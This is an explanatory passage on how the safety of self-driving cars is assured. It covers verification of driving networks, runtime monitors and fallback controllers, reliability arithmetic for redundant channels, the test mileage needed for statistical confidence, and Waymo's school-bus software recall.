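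At one runway, the predicted failure region at night was smaller in one corner than it was in the morning, and slightly larger in another. By day, the network sometimes misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. At night it was too dark for the network to detect that marking, so the aircraft stayed on the runway. From other starting points, the darkness hid the centreline itself, and the aircraft left the runway only at night.

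This was not a proof either. Standard reachability analysis needs a formula for what the camera sees from every position, which is very hard to obtain. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a second network on about a million simulator samples to approximate the failure region, which may therefore leave out real failures. The analysis took about 15 hours, while simulating all the trajectories would have taken an estimated 70 days. Three times of day are also too few to show whether the change from one to the next is gradual.

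### Network size, pedestrians and the real road

The National Academies' complaint that proof methods do not scale to large networks has a theoretical basis. Deciding whether a network built from ReLU neurons, the most common kind, has a given property is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Memory is a more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. They also completed a proof for a large image classifier on one problem from CIFAR-100, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels. The camera in the steering study produced 640 × 480 images, which the team cropped and shrank to 84 × 28 for the highway networks.

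Transformers, which many newer driving systems use, are even harder to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). After seven annual competitions between verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real computers round, so a result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

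There is no general definition of what makes an image contain a pedestrian, and more computing power would not provide one. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance, argue that nobody can write the specification of a perception system as constraints to prove. A verifier can show that small changes to one photograph leave the answer the same, but the size of "small" is arbitrary, and nobody can list all the photographs for which this should hold. Their description of the research as in its infancy is out of date, since the work they cite ends around 2020, but faster verifiers have not supplied the definition. Ghalan and colleagues do without one by comparing the network's steering in fog with its steering in clear weather, so a network that steers wrongly in clear weather can still pass.

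A proof also applies to the real world only as far as its model is accurate. The proof for two cars in one lane doesn't cover a third car that cuts in from the next lane. The brake command that could speed the car up shows how easily a model can differ even from a simulator, let alone a real road.

Supporters reply that engineers should limit the proof to the controller and make an assumption about perception. A controller that receives a few numbers, such as gaps and speeds, is far easier to verify than a camera network, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes controllers with several fully connected layers as "relatively straightforward to verify". The assumption might be that the measured gap is never more than 3 m too long. In the braking example, the rear car would then have to brake while the measured gap was still above 28 m instead of 25 m, and the proof would cover every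 error up to 3 m. During the drive, a runtime monitor would check that the assumption still held, perhaps by comparing the camera with lidar.

This is probably the most practical way to use proof in a car, but the car can still fail suddenly if the proof's assumption is false. If the camera network misses a lorry altogether, the controller receives data showing an empty road rather than a gap that is 3 m too long. The proof then no longer applies, and the car's safety depends on whether the monitor detects the error while there is still room to stop.

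## The view that the monitor and fallback should be verified instead of the network

Some engineers accept that nobody can yet verify a large driving network, so they look for designs that don't require it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current standards on their own by putting most of the verification effort into the monitor, the switching logic and the safety controller. If this works, the network's performance can fail suddenly instead of declining gradually, as long as the car detects the failure early enough and ends the trip safely.

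### Main controller, monitor and fallback

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, often called a safety cage when used in cars. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components. The main controller, here the network, performs well but has no safety guarantee. A simple safe controller is the fallback. A runtime monitor applies a switching rule that determines which of the two controls the car. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

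*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can be far less capable than the network. A controller that can only brake in its lane could not complete a trip, but it may be simple enough to prove correct.

The switching rule is harder to design, because if the monitor switches only once the car is in danger, it is too late for the fallback to act. In the earlier example, a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its fallback can stop it in 43.3 m. Suppose the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 s, and the worst thing the network can do between checks is accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car could be 2 m closer and travelling at 20.3 m/s, and the fallback would then need 44.5 m to stop it. The network may therefore keep control only while the gap is more than 46.5 m.

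The monitor leaves the network in control only after confirming that the fallback will still be able to stop the car at the next check, whatever the network does until then. So if the fallback can stop the car at the start, it always can. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or training data, so it still holds after retraining. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for this kind of change, to try out new controllers and install updates on running systems.

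On real roads, a monitor has to check more than the distance to one obstacle. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods also check for future collisions, the edges of the road and whether the fallback manoeuvre is feasible. Some monitors run a reachability analysis during the drive, within a fixed time budget.

In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control for good once it has taken over, so a single false alarm would end the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after an unsafe command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the requirement to prove the fallback safe in advance with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16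 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

### Proofs of the switching logic

A car has several computers and data networks, and often more than one fallback, so switching control to a fallback can go wrong. Two computers might both try to steer, or each might wait for the other. Engineers can search for such errors with a model checker, a program that checks whether any state that a model of the system can reach violates a requirement.

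*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) presents a system with a main channel, a simpler safety channel and four degraded modes. If the safety channel has a fault, the main channel drives to a repair shop. If the main channel has the fault, the safety channel pulls over gently. After certain further faults, the safety channel switches off the main computer and stops quickly, in the lane if necessary. The last resort is to brake without using sensors.

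The team proved five requirements, including that exactly one working component is always in control. Their final model had over a billion states. An earlier version passed every check when the data network could hold one or two waiting messages, but with three it could get stuck, because reports about a faulty sensor filled the network and blocked the command to change mode. Few road tests would have produced that combination, and the team found the problem before anyone built the system.

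*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to a BMW system that was already in road tests. The switching logic consisted of seven linked state machines and had to activate a working fallback within 200 ms of a failure. The team checked 48 single faults and all 2,256 ordered pairs of them. The pairs alone took seven days. They found one case in which two operating modes became active at once, which involved precise timing while a communication link recovered.

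Both proofs concern what happens after the car has detected a fault. Fu and colleagues assume that every fault is permanent and always detected, and they allow only combinations of faults for which some degraded mode remains. Their example faults include an object that the sensors miss, so the proof assumes that the car detects the miss, which is the point in dispute. Schmid and colleagues cover electrical and electronic failures, and they model a corrupted message as a missing one because the receiver can recognise the corruption. Nothing therefore triggers the switching logic when a camera network overlooks a lorry.

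### The dependability cage

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues added a monitor that examines the road directly. They developed their "dependability cage" for a self-driving parcel van that meets the postman near the delivery area, then drives from stop to stop while he delivers on foot.

The cage checks two requirements. The first is that the van must not hit a stationary obstacle. The cage uses the speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone ahead of the van, then counts the lidar points inside it. If the count exceeds a threshold, the cage treats the zone as blocked. It does not need to recognise an object to stop for it. The second requirement is that the light must be good enough for the camera. The cage measures this by the sharpness of the image, which falls at night or when leaves cover the lens.

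If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts a remote control centre, where an operator watches live data from the sensors. What happens next depends on the obstacle:

- If a bin partly blocks the lane, the operator can switch the van to limited autonomous driving, which reduces the required safety distance so that it can squeeze past. The operator watches and can stop it. Once it is through, the operator has to confirm the return to full autonomy.
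- If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until they leave and then restores full autonomy.
- If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the postman to remove them.

The operator can also drive the van remotely. In the first case, though, the van gets past the bin because a person has relaxed the rule that stopped it. Its safety then depends partly on that person's judgement, which model checking has not covered.

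The team first ran the whole delivery round with a 1:8 scale model car on a track of black mats. They then moved to a full-sized electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick, where sunlight added noise to the lidar data and the vehicle handled differently from the model car. They had to filter out ghost points and recalibrate the safe zone. After these changes, they drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s, and the cage detected the object. In another test, the cage detected a translucent bag they had put over the camera.

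These results show that the cage can work, but not how often it does. Aniculaesei and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative and give no rates of missed obstacles or false alarms. They write that the system requested the emergency stop "1 m before impact". Even at 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.1 m to stop, so a request at that point would come too late. They may mean that the vehicle stopped 1 m short of the object, but they report no stopping distances.

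The word "verifiable" in the paper's subtitle applies to the component that switches between modes. The team built it as a deterministic state machine, which a model checker can check against the safety requirements. A qualified code generator then turned it into software. The check shows that the van is always in one of four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving or emergency stop. It also shows that, if sensor and radio delays are negligible, the van stays in a safe state while control passes between the van and the operator. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s adds 2 m to the distance the van covers before it responds.

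The check does not establish that enough lidar points will land on a real obstacle, or that a blurred image will always fall below the sharpness threshold. On the test track, the team had to change the safe zone and the lidar processing.

### Reliability figures for computers that break

Reliability engineers have a well-developed method for calculating how often a degrading system will fail. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) applies it to a car whose computers run both critical software, such as automated driving, and non-critical software, such as entertainment. Each critical task has a dormant backup on another computer, and non-critical software can use the backup's space until it is needed. If the computer running the critical task breaks, the backup starts and the non-critical software shuts down.

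In their model, each computer has a constant failure rate λ, so it still works after time t with probability e^(−λt) and its mean time to failure is 1/λ, or 100 time units for their value of λ = 0.01. A driving task runs on computer A and has its backup on computer B. The task is lost only when both computers have failed, which takes 150 units on average. An entertainment program that occupies the backup's space on B is lost as soon as either computer fails, which takes 50 units on average. Without the backup scheme, each program would last 100 units on average.

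In simulations with ten computers and 40 applications, critical software was as reliable under this scheme as with backups that run all the time on capacity reserved for them. For a balanced mix of applications, the scheme needed 80% less extra computing capacity. The mean time to failure of non-critical software fell by up to 55.6%, with the largest drop when 30 of the 40 applications were critical. Weiss and colleagues do not rank the critical applications against each other, because the failure of any of them could endanger people.

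How long an application lasts also depends on where its software runs. When the team packed each application onto as few computers as possible, applications without backups lasted almost 100 units on average, compared with about 25 when their tasks were scattered. The packed applications even outlasted critical applications that had backups but whose tasks were spread over 6.5 computers.

None of these figures applies to a network that makes mistakes while its computer is working. In the simulations, computers regularly send each other a signal, called a heartbeat, and a missing heartbeat reveals a failure. If a network misses a lorry, the heartbeat continues as normal. Even if something else revealed the error, starting the backup would not help, because the backup is a copy of the same network and would miss the lorry too.

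A network's failure rate also varies too much with conditions to be modeled as constant. A computer's chance of failing in the next hour is roughly the same in sun and fog, whereas a network might make no serious mistakes for months of clear weather and then miss most pedestrians on one foggy morning. A yearly average would be far too high for the clear days and far too low for that morning. The relevant figure is the probability of failure per demand (each occasion when the system has to respond to a hazard), which must be estimated separately for each condition.

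### When both channels fail together

Two different channels should do better than two copies of one network. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as fog that blinds both. The joint failure probability is then

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵,

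or about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Even if engineers eliminated every other failure in both channels, the result would hardly change. To get back to about one in 50 million, they would have to reduce the shared portion from one failure in ten to one in 10,000.

Fog can make joint failures more likely even when it doesn't blind both channels at once. Suppose that 1% of demands occur in fog, that each channel fails on 1% of those demands, and that neither ever fails in clear air. Each channel then fails on one in 10,000 demands overall. If their failures were independent across all demands, they would fail together on one in 100 million. But because the same demands are difficult for both, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in a million, even if their failures within the fog are independent. Bishop,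 Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* that it is easy to claim that two diverse channels are more reliable than one, but it can be difficult to assess how reliable the pair is.

The failures of two neural networks may overlap heavily. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found it hard to get the correlation between two networks' errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and architectures. At that correlation, the second network fails in about half of the cases where the first one fails.

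| Relation between two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands | Both fail together |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100 million |
| Fail only in fog (1% of demands), independently of each other | 1 in 1 million |
| A tenth of failures share a cause | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.5 | about 1 in 20,000 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, since errors as rare as one in 10,000 might overlap less than the more common errors researchers can measure. That assumption needs evidence, though, and collecting it would take a huge number of demands.

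Using different kinds of sensor helps in some conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera but the radar still measures distances correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption for isolated effects like this. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when the sensors are misaligned although each seems healthy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that it matters whether two channels fail in the same way. Comparing them reveals a fault if one reports a lorry and the other an empty road, but not if both wrongly report an empty road.

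Engineers can avoid assuming independence by using a method that favours very simple monitors. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex channel paired with one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. Suppose engineers put the probability that the simple channel contains any fault at one in 1,000. If it has none, it never fails. If it has one, they can assume the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex channel does. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, the probability that both channels fail on a given demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call such a product a conservative bound, but warn that engineers cannot generally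 multiply the two channels' failure rates.

This is probably the best quantitative argument for verifying the monitor instead of the network. Its weak point is the claim that the simple channel may be perfect. That is plausible for a rule that counts lidar points and for the logic that switches modes, but much less plausible for the whole chain from the road surface to the alarm, because heavy fog can hide an obstacle from the lidar even if the rule is faultless.

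### Detecting danger in an unfamiliar scene

To detect that a network has missed a pedestrian, a monitor apparently has to detect the pedestrian itself. A monitor that can do this reliably could be used to drive the car, and one that can't will tend to miss the same pedestrians as the network. The problem is worst for scenes unlike anything in the training data, since recognising that a scene is unfamiliar in a way that matters may take as much understanding as driving through it. Aniculaesei and colleagues left measuring novelty to future work, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) now includes an anomaly monitor in the design.

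Supporters reply that the monitor has an easier task than the network. The network has to choose a path and a speed, but the monitor only has to determine whether continuing is clearly safe, and it can raise the alarm if it isn't. The cage takes this cautious approach by treating any sufficiently large group of lidar points as an obstacle.

A cautious monitor raises false alarms. At ten checks per second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, independently of the others, the car would stop unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. To reduce this to once in 100 hours, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million checks. Engineers can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, to filter out brief noise, but at 20 m/s the car travels another 8 m between the first alarm and the fifth. Unnecessary stops can be dangerous, particularly on a motorway.

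The reply is convincing for hazards that produce a simple physical signal, such as a solid object in the car's path. It is weaker for a red light, a hole in the road or a child behind a parked van, because none of these puts lidar points in the safe zone. To protect the child, a cautious rule would have to slow the car beside every parked van, which careful human drivers already do to some extent.

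## The view that no evidence gathered before deployment is enough

Graded tests, proofs and verified monitors all provide evidence before deployment. Sceptics accept that this evidence is useful, but argue that the failures that matter are too rare and varied for any practical amount of it to show that a car is safe enough. Reliability engineers first made this argument about software in aircraft and other safety-critical systems.

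### What a clean record shows

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this target would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs during testing helps too little. For one program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

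*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that someone with no prior opinion of a program who watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

If a car's failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The tester wants a car whose failure rate is slightly above the target to have at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05, with r as the target rate, gives n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r miles.

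The United States had 1.02 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to a federal estimate reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026). A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. One death during the test would raise the required distance to 465 million miles, and two would raise it to 617 million.

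Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation with the 2013 death rate and added two harder goals.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
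| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. On an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting the cars operate on a large scale. Jones's 100,000 cars would be on the road only after someone had decided to allow that.

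Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At an average of 25 mph, the US road death rate is about one per four million hours of driving. That is about 250 times the rate Littlewood and Strigini quote for catastrophic failures in airliners, which is one per billion hours. A large commercial fleet can therefore collect enough miles within a few years, whereas no airline could collect enough hours. But the fleet collects those miles while carrying passengers and driving among other road users.

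### Why a curve costs more than an average

These mileages apply to a failure rate averaged over all driving. The claim that performance declines gradually covers every severity of every condition, and each combination has its own failure rate.

British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini allowed no one to assume a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the 3/r rule, showing that a car's average failure rate is below this takes about 30,000 clean runs, drawn at random from the whole operational design domain. A thousand simulators running one-minute tests could finish in half an hour. But the earlier example of ten factors with five levels each has 9,765,625 cells, and the average would barely change if the car failed every time in one of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 in a single cell also takes about 30,000 clean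 runs, so the same simulators would need about 560 years to test every cell.

Butler and Finelli noticed a version of this problem. They wrote that if a program's chance of failure varies during a flight, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in the flight, which takes even more testing.

Supporters of graded testing can reply that they never planned to fill every cell. Running the 1,845 scenarios from the earlier example 30,000 times each would occupy the thousand simulators for about 38 days, which is feasible for a large developer. Even a system ten times better than required would record a failure in about a quarter of the cells, so those would need more runs. Methods for estimating rare failures with fewer simulated runs could shorten the testing. The number of runs is prohibitive mainly for full coverage, or for tests on real roads, where nobody can arrange 30,000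 encounters with a pedestrian in fog of a given density.

The sceptics have a second objection to testing only some cells. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great, so testers cannot assume continuity between one condition and another. They were writing about conventional programs, whereas fog does stress a camera, and more of it usually makes detection harder. But one steering network deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, so relying on that pattern is risky.

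### Rare conditions in large numbers

Koopman, who with Shelton measured graceful degradation in a lift, is now one of the best-known sceptics of claims about self-driving safety. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that test-driving a car and fixing failures as they appear might never make it safe if real-world surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, each kind of surprise is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that the car keeps meeting new ones.

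Two hypothetical cars each meet a surprise they cannot handle once every 100,000 miles. The first car faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles. After ten million miles, its developers have probably seen every kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second car faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. After 100 million miles, its developers have seen about 1,000 failures of some 950 different kinds. Fixing all of these perfectly would reduce the failure rate by only 9.5%. Halving the rate would take almost 700 million miles.

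Training has the same problem as testing. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of tickets will probably not include even though they are arguably the most important outcome.

Good evidence shows that such distributions occur in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. The evidence for driving is weaker, and Koopman claims only that a heavy tail could defeat this method. One general response can also deal with many surprises. A monitor that stops for any solid object doesn't need separate fixes for a mattress, a sofa and a fallen tree. Nobody has a reliable count of the kinds of surprise that defeat the whole car, including its monitor and fallback, which is the number that matters.

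### Each update starts a new record

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to the same mailing list, points out that every software update or change in the cars' operating environment may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly.

On a strict reading of this view, each week's software would have to build its own safety record, and a week of driving would provide too little evidence. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving two million miles a week in late 2025. A week without a death would show only that the death rate was below 150 per 100 million miles, nearly 150 times the human rate.

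The strict reading goes too far, because a change to the way a car parks does not make its motorway miles irrelevant. But it is hard to know which miles still count, because retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has not done this is to run the new version for a long time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version needs some road testing, because models of how reliability grows over successive versions cannot support the claim by themselves.

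### Waymo and the school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

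Waymo traced the fault to software it had released from 20 August 2025 onwards. According to its recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a car had yielded to a bus, the software could treat the car as being in the way and drive on, although the sensors were working normally throughout.

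Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By 1 December, the Austin school district had reported a 20th citation, which it said came after the update (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December.

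In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to determine whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy, according to Reuters (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

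NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents came from the original fault, the fix or something else. The update may also have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. Only 13 weeks passed between the August release and the completed update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. At a constant weekly rate, four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the update, so a majority smaller than that is consistent with a real improvement.

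Even so, the case supports the argument from updates fairly well. Waymo had driven over 100 million miles, yet it released software with this fault and then expressed confidence in a fix whose success is now in question. The case gives little support to the argument from rare conditions, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day and a simulator can easily include one. It also isn't an example of a sudden drop on a degradation curve, since no condition was getting worse. It is unclear from Waymo's description whether a trained model or a hand-written rule caused the vehicles to drive on.

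### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Strigini himself thinks it unrealistic to judge a car by its test mileage alone, because nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with the evidence from test miles. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the death rate is below some value g. The method then assumes the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief.

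Suppose that g is a hundredth of the human death rate r. The least favourable case puts the 90% exactly at g and the other 10% just above r. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is worse than human drivers have fallen from 0.1/0.9 to

(0.1/0.9) × e^(−(r − g)n).

For 95% confidence, these odds must fall to 0.05/0.95. At the 2026 death rate, that takes 74 million miles instead of 294 million. At the 2013 rate, it takes 69 million instead of 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also makes this second comparison.

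The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 292 million miles, almost as many as someone who ignores all earlier evidence. Being 90% sure that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief, and it would have to rest on the same tests, proofs and monitors that the sceptics doubt.

A single death would also raise the method's requirement from 74 million miles to at least 530 million, because a death is much less likely if the rate is g than if it is r. In an example with 43 deaths in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. A later extension, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), drops the assumption that successive miles are independent, which matters if a fleet keeps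 driving the same streets. Strigini concluded in 2025 that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### Learning from the first fleets

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulation designed to change as results come in. Staged release of this kind starts from the sceptics' conclusion and is meant to limit harm while the missing evidence accumulates.

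Keeping a pilot to ten million miles limits the harm, but it also limits what the pilot can show about deaths. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about one death on average over that distance, with a 36% chance of causing none. Injuries are more informative. Human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries over the same distance, while cars ten times as dangerous would cause 77, a difference that would be easy to detect. The regulator could then stop the pilot early, provided that the cars' failures cause injuries before they cause deaths.

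According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so at two million miles a week they would have reached 161 million in about February 2026. That is the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo claims much larger reductions, reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers have in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, though NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. Koopman warns that the human baseline is hard to establish, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one.

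Even if the figures are exactly right, they do not rule out sudden failure. Suppose the cars have serious crashes 20 times as often as people do in one kind of condition, which makes up 0.1% of the miles, and 93% less often everywhere else. The overall reduction would still be 91%. Studying that condition separately would not settle the question quickly, because it would account for only 200,000 of 200 million miles. Having no serious crashes over that distance would show only that they happen there less than once every 67,000 miles.

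A low average does show that the fleet causes little total harm in the places and conditions where it already drives. That total includes harm from any sudden failures that caused crashes there, so a low average is a strong argument for letting the fleet continue. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that being safer than a human driver on average is not enough, partly because total harm can fall while risk shifts from some people to others. Children getting off school buses are one group who could face more risk in this way. Waymo said in December 2025 that the school-bus violations had injured nobody, so they would not have raised its injury-crash rate. Peña cited a twelvefold reduction in pedestrian injury crashes in the same statement that announced the recall.

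## Whether performance falls gradually between the conditions tested

Researchers who test a driving system at graded levels of severity assume that its performance changes steadily between those levels. Sceptics reply that nothing guarantees this. Measured degradation curves can help settle the question. Published curves show both gradual declines and sudden drops, though the way experimenters average their results can make the two hard to tell apart.

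Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, made an early attempt to find the point at which a driving network becomes unusable. They took a small network that steers a car in a toy simulator and added the same amount to every pixel value, from −120 to +120 in steps of one, on a scale of 0 to 255. At +40 the steering still followed the correct angle, at +80 it barely did, and at +120 the network was no longer steering. They proposed that the car hand over control beyond a shift of about 40 in either direction. They chose this limit by comparing plots 40 units apart, so the comparison doesn't show how abruptly the steering failed between those points.

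### One, two and three changes at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested larger networks on five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that redraws recordings of real drives to match the simulated car's movements. Each policy (a network that turns camera images into steering and throttle) learned from 14 drives recorded on dry rural roads on summer days, with cars as the other road users. The researchers then changed one, two or three factors and ran 100 episodes in each new environment. An episode succeeded if the car completed all 200 time steps.

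Some policies learned only from those 14 drives. Others used a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images or of images and text. The team kept the foundation model fixed and trained only a small network to turn its output into driving commands.

| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
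| Vision transformer | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Vision transformer given 16 frames | 61% | 61% | 46% | 37% |
| Vision transformer on features from BLIP-2 | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% |

The convolutional network lost 59 points at the first change and less than two more after that. Policies built on two other foundation models, CLIP and DINO, stayed between 82% and 89% after any number of changes. The transformer that received 16 frames lost almost nothing at the first change, but this is not reassuring because it had already failed in 39% of episodes in the environment it was trained for.

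These figures are not quite degradation curves, because the number of changes doesn't measure how severe they are. The test has nothing halfway between a rural road and a city street. The 59-point loss therefore followed a large change, and it could have built up gradually or all at once.

### Why one factor at a time misleads

The BLIP-2 policy's success rate dropped sharply in one environment, although the line showing its average is nearly flat. With one factor changed, the policy averaged 89% across five environments. It succeeded in 92% to 98% of episodes in autumn, in spring, at night and with animals, but in only 60.6% on a city street.

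| City environment, in summer | Factors changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day, cars | 1 | 60.6% |
| Dry, day, animals | 2 | 63.6% |
| Rain, day, cars | 2 | 80.7% |
| Dry, night, cars | 2 | 84.8% |
| Rain, day, animals | 3 | 84.8% |
| Dry, night, animals | 3 | 86.0% |

The policy's success rate fell by 39.4 percentage points when only the setting changed to the city, and by 7.9 when only the time changed to night. If these losses added up, success in the city at night would be 52.7%, but it was 84.8%. With 100 episodes per environment, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes the important edges in the image stand out again. Another possible explanation is that the streets filmed at night were easier to drive than those filmed by day.

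The city results also explain why the average rises from 88% to 90% at the third change. Only three environments have three changes, and none of them is a dry city street by day. Without that kind of street, the averages are 96%, 92% and 90%. The flat averages in the first table therefore combine a gradual decline in most places with a drop of nearly 40 points in one.

One factor can also worsen the effect of another. Averaged over policies, switching from day to night reduced performance by 31%, as did switching from a rural road to a city, but switching from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. Some of that difference probably comes from the policies rather than the conditions. Only a policy trained on spring can be tested on a switch from spring to summer, and the spring policy learned from five drives and had the lowest average performance of the three training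 seasons the team compared.

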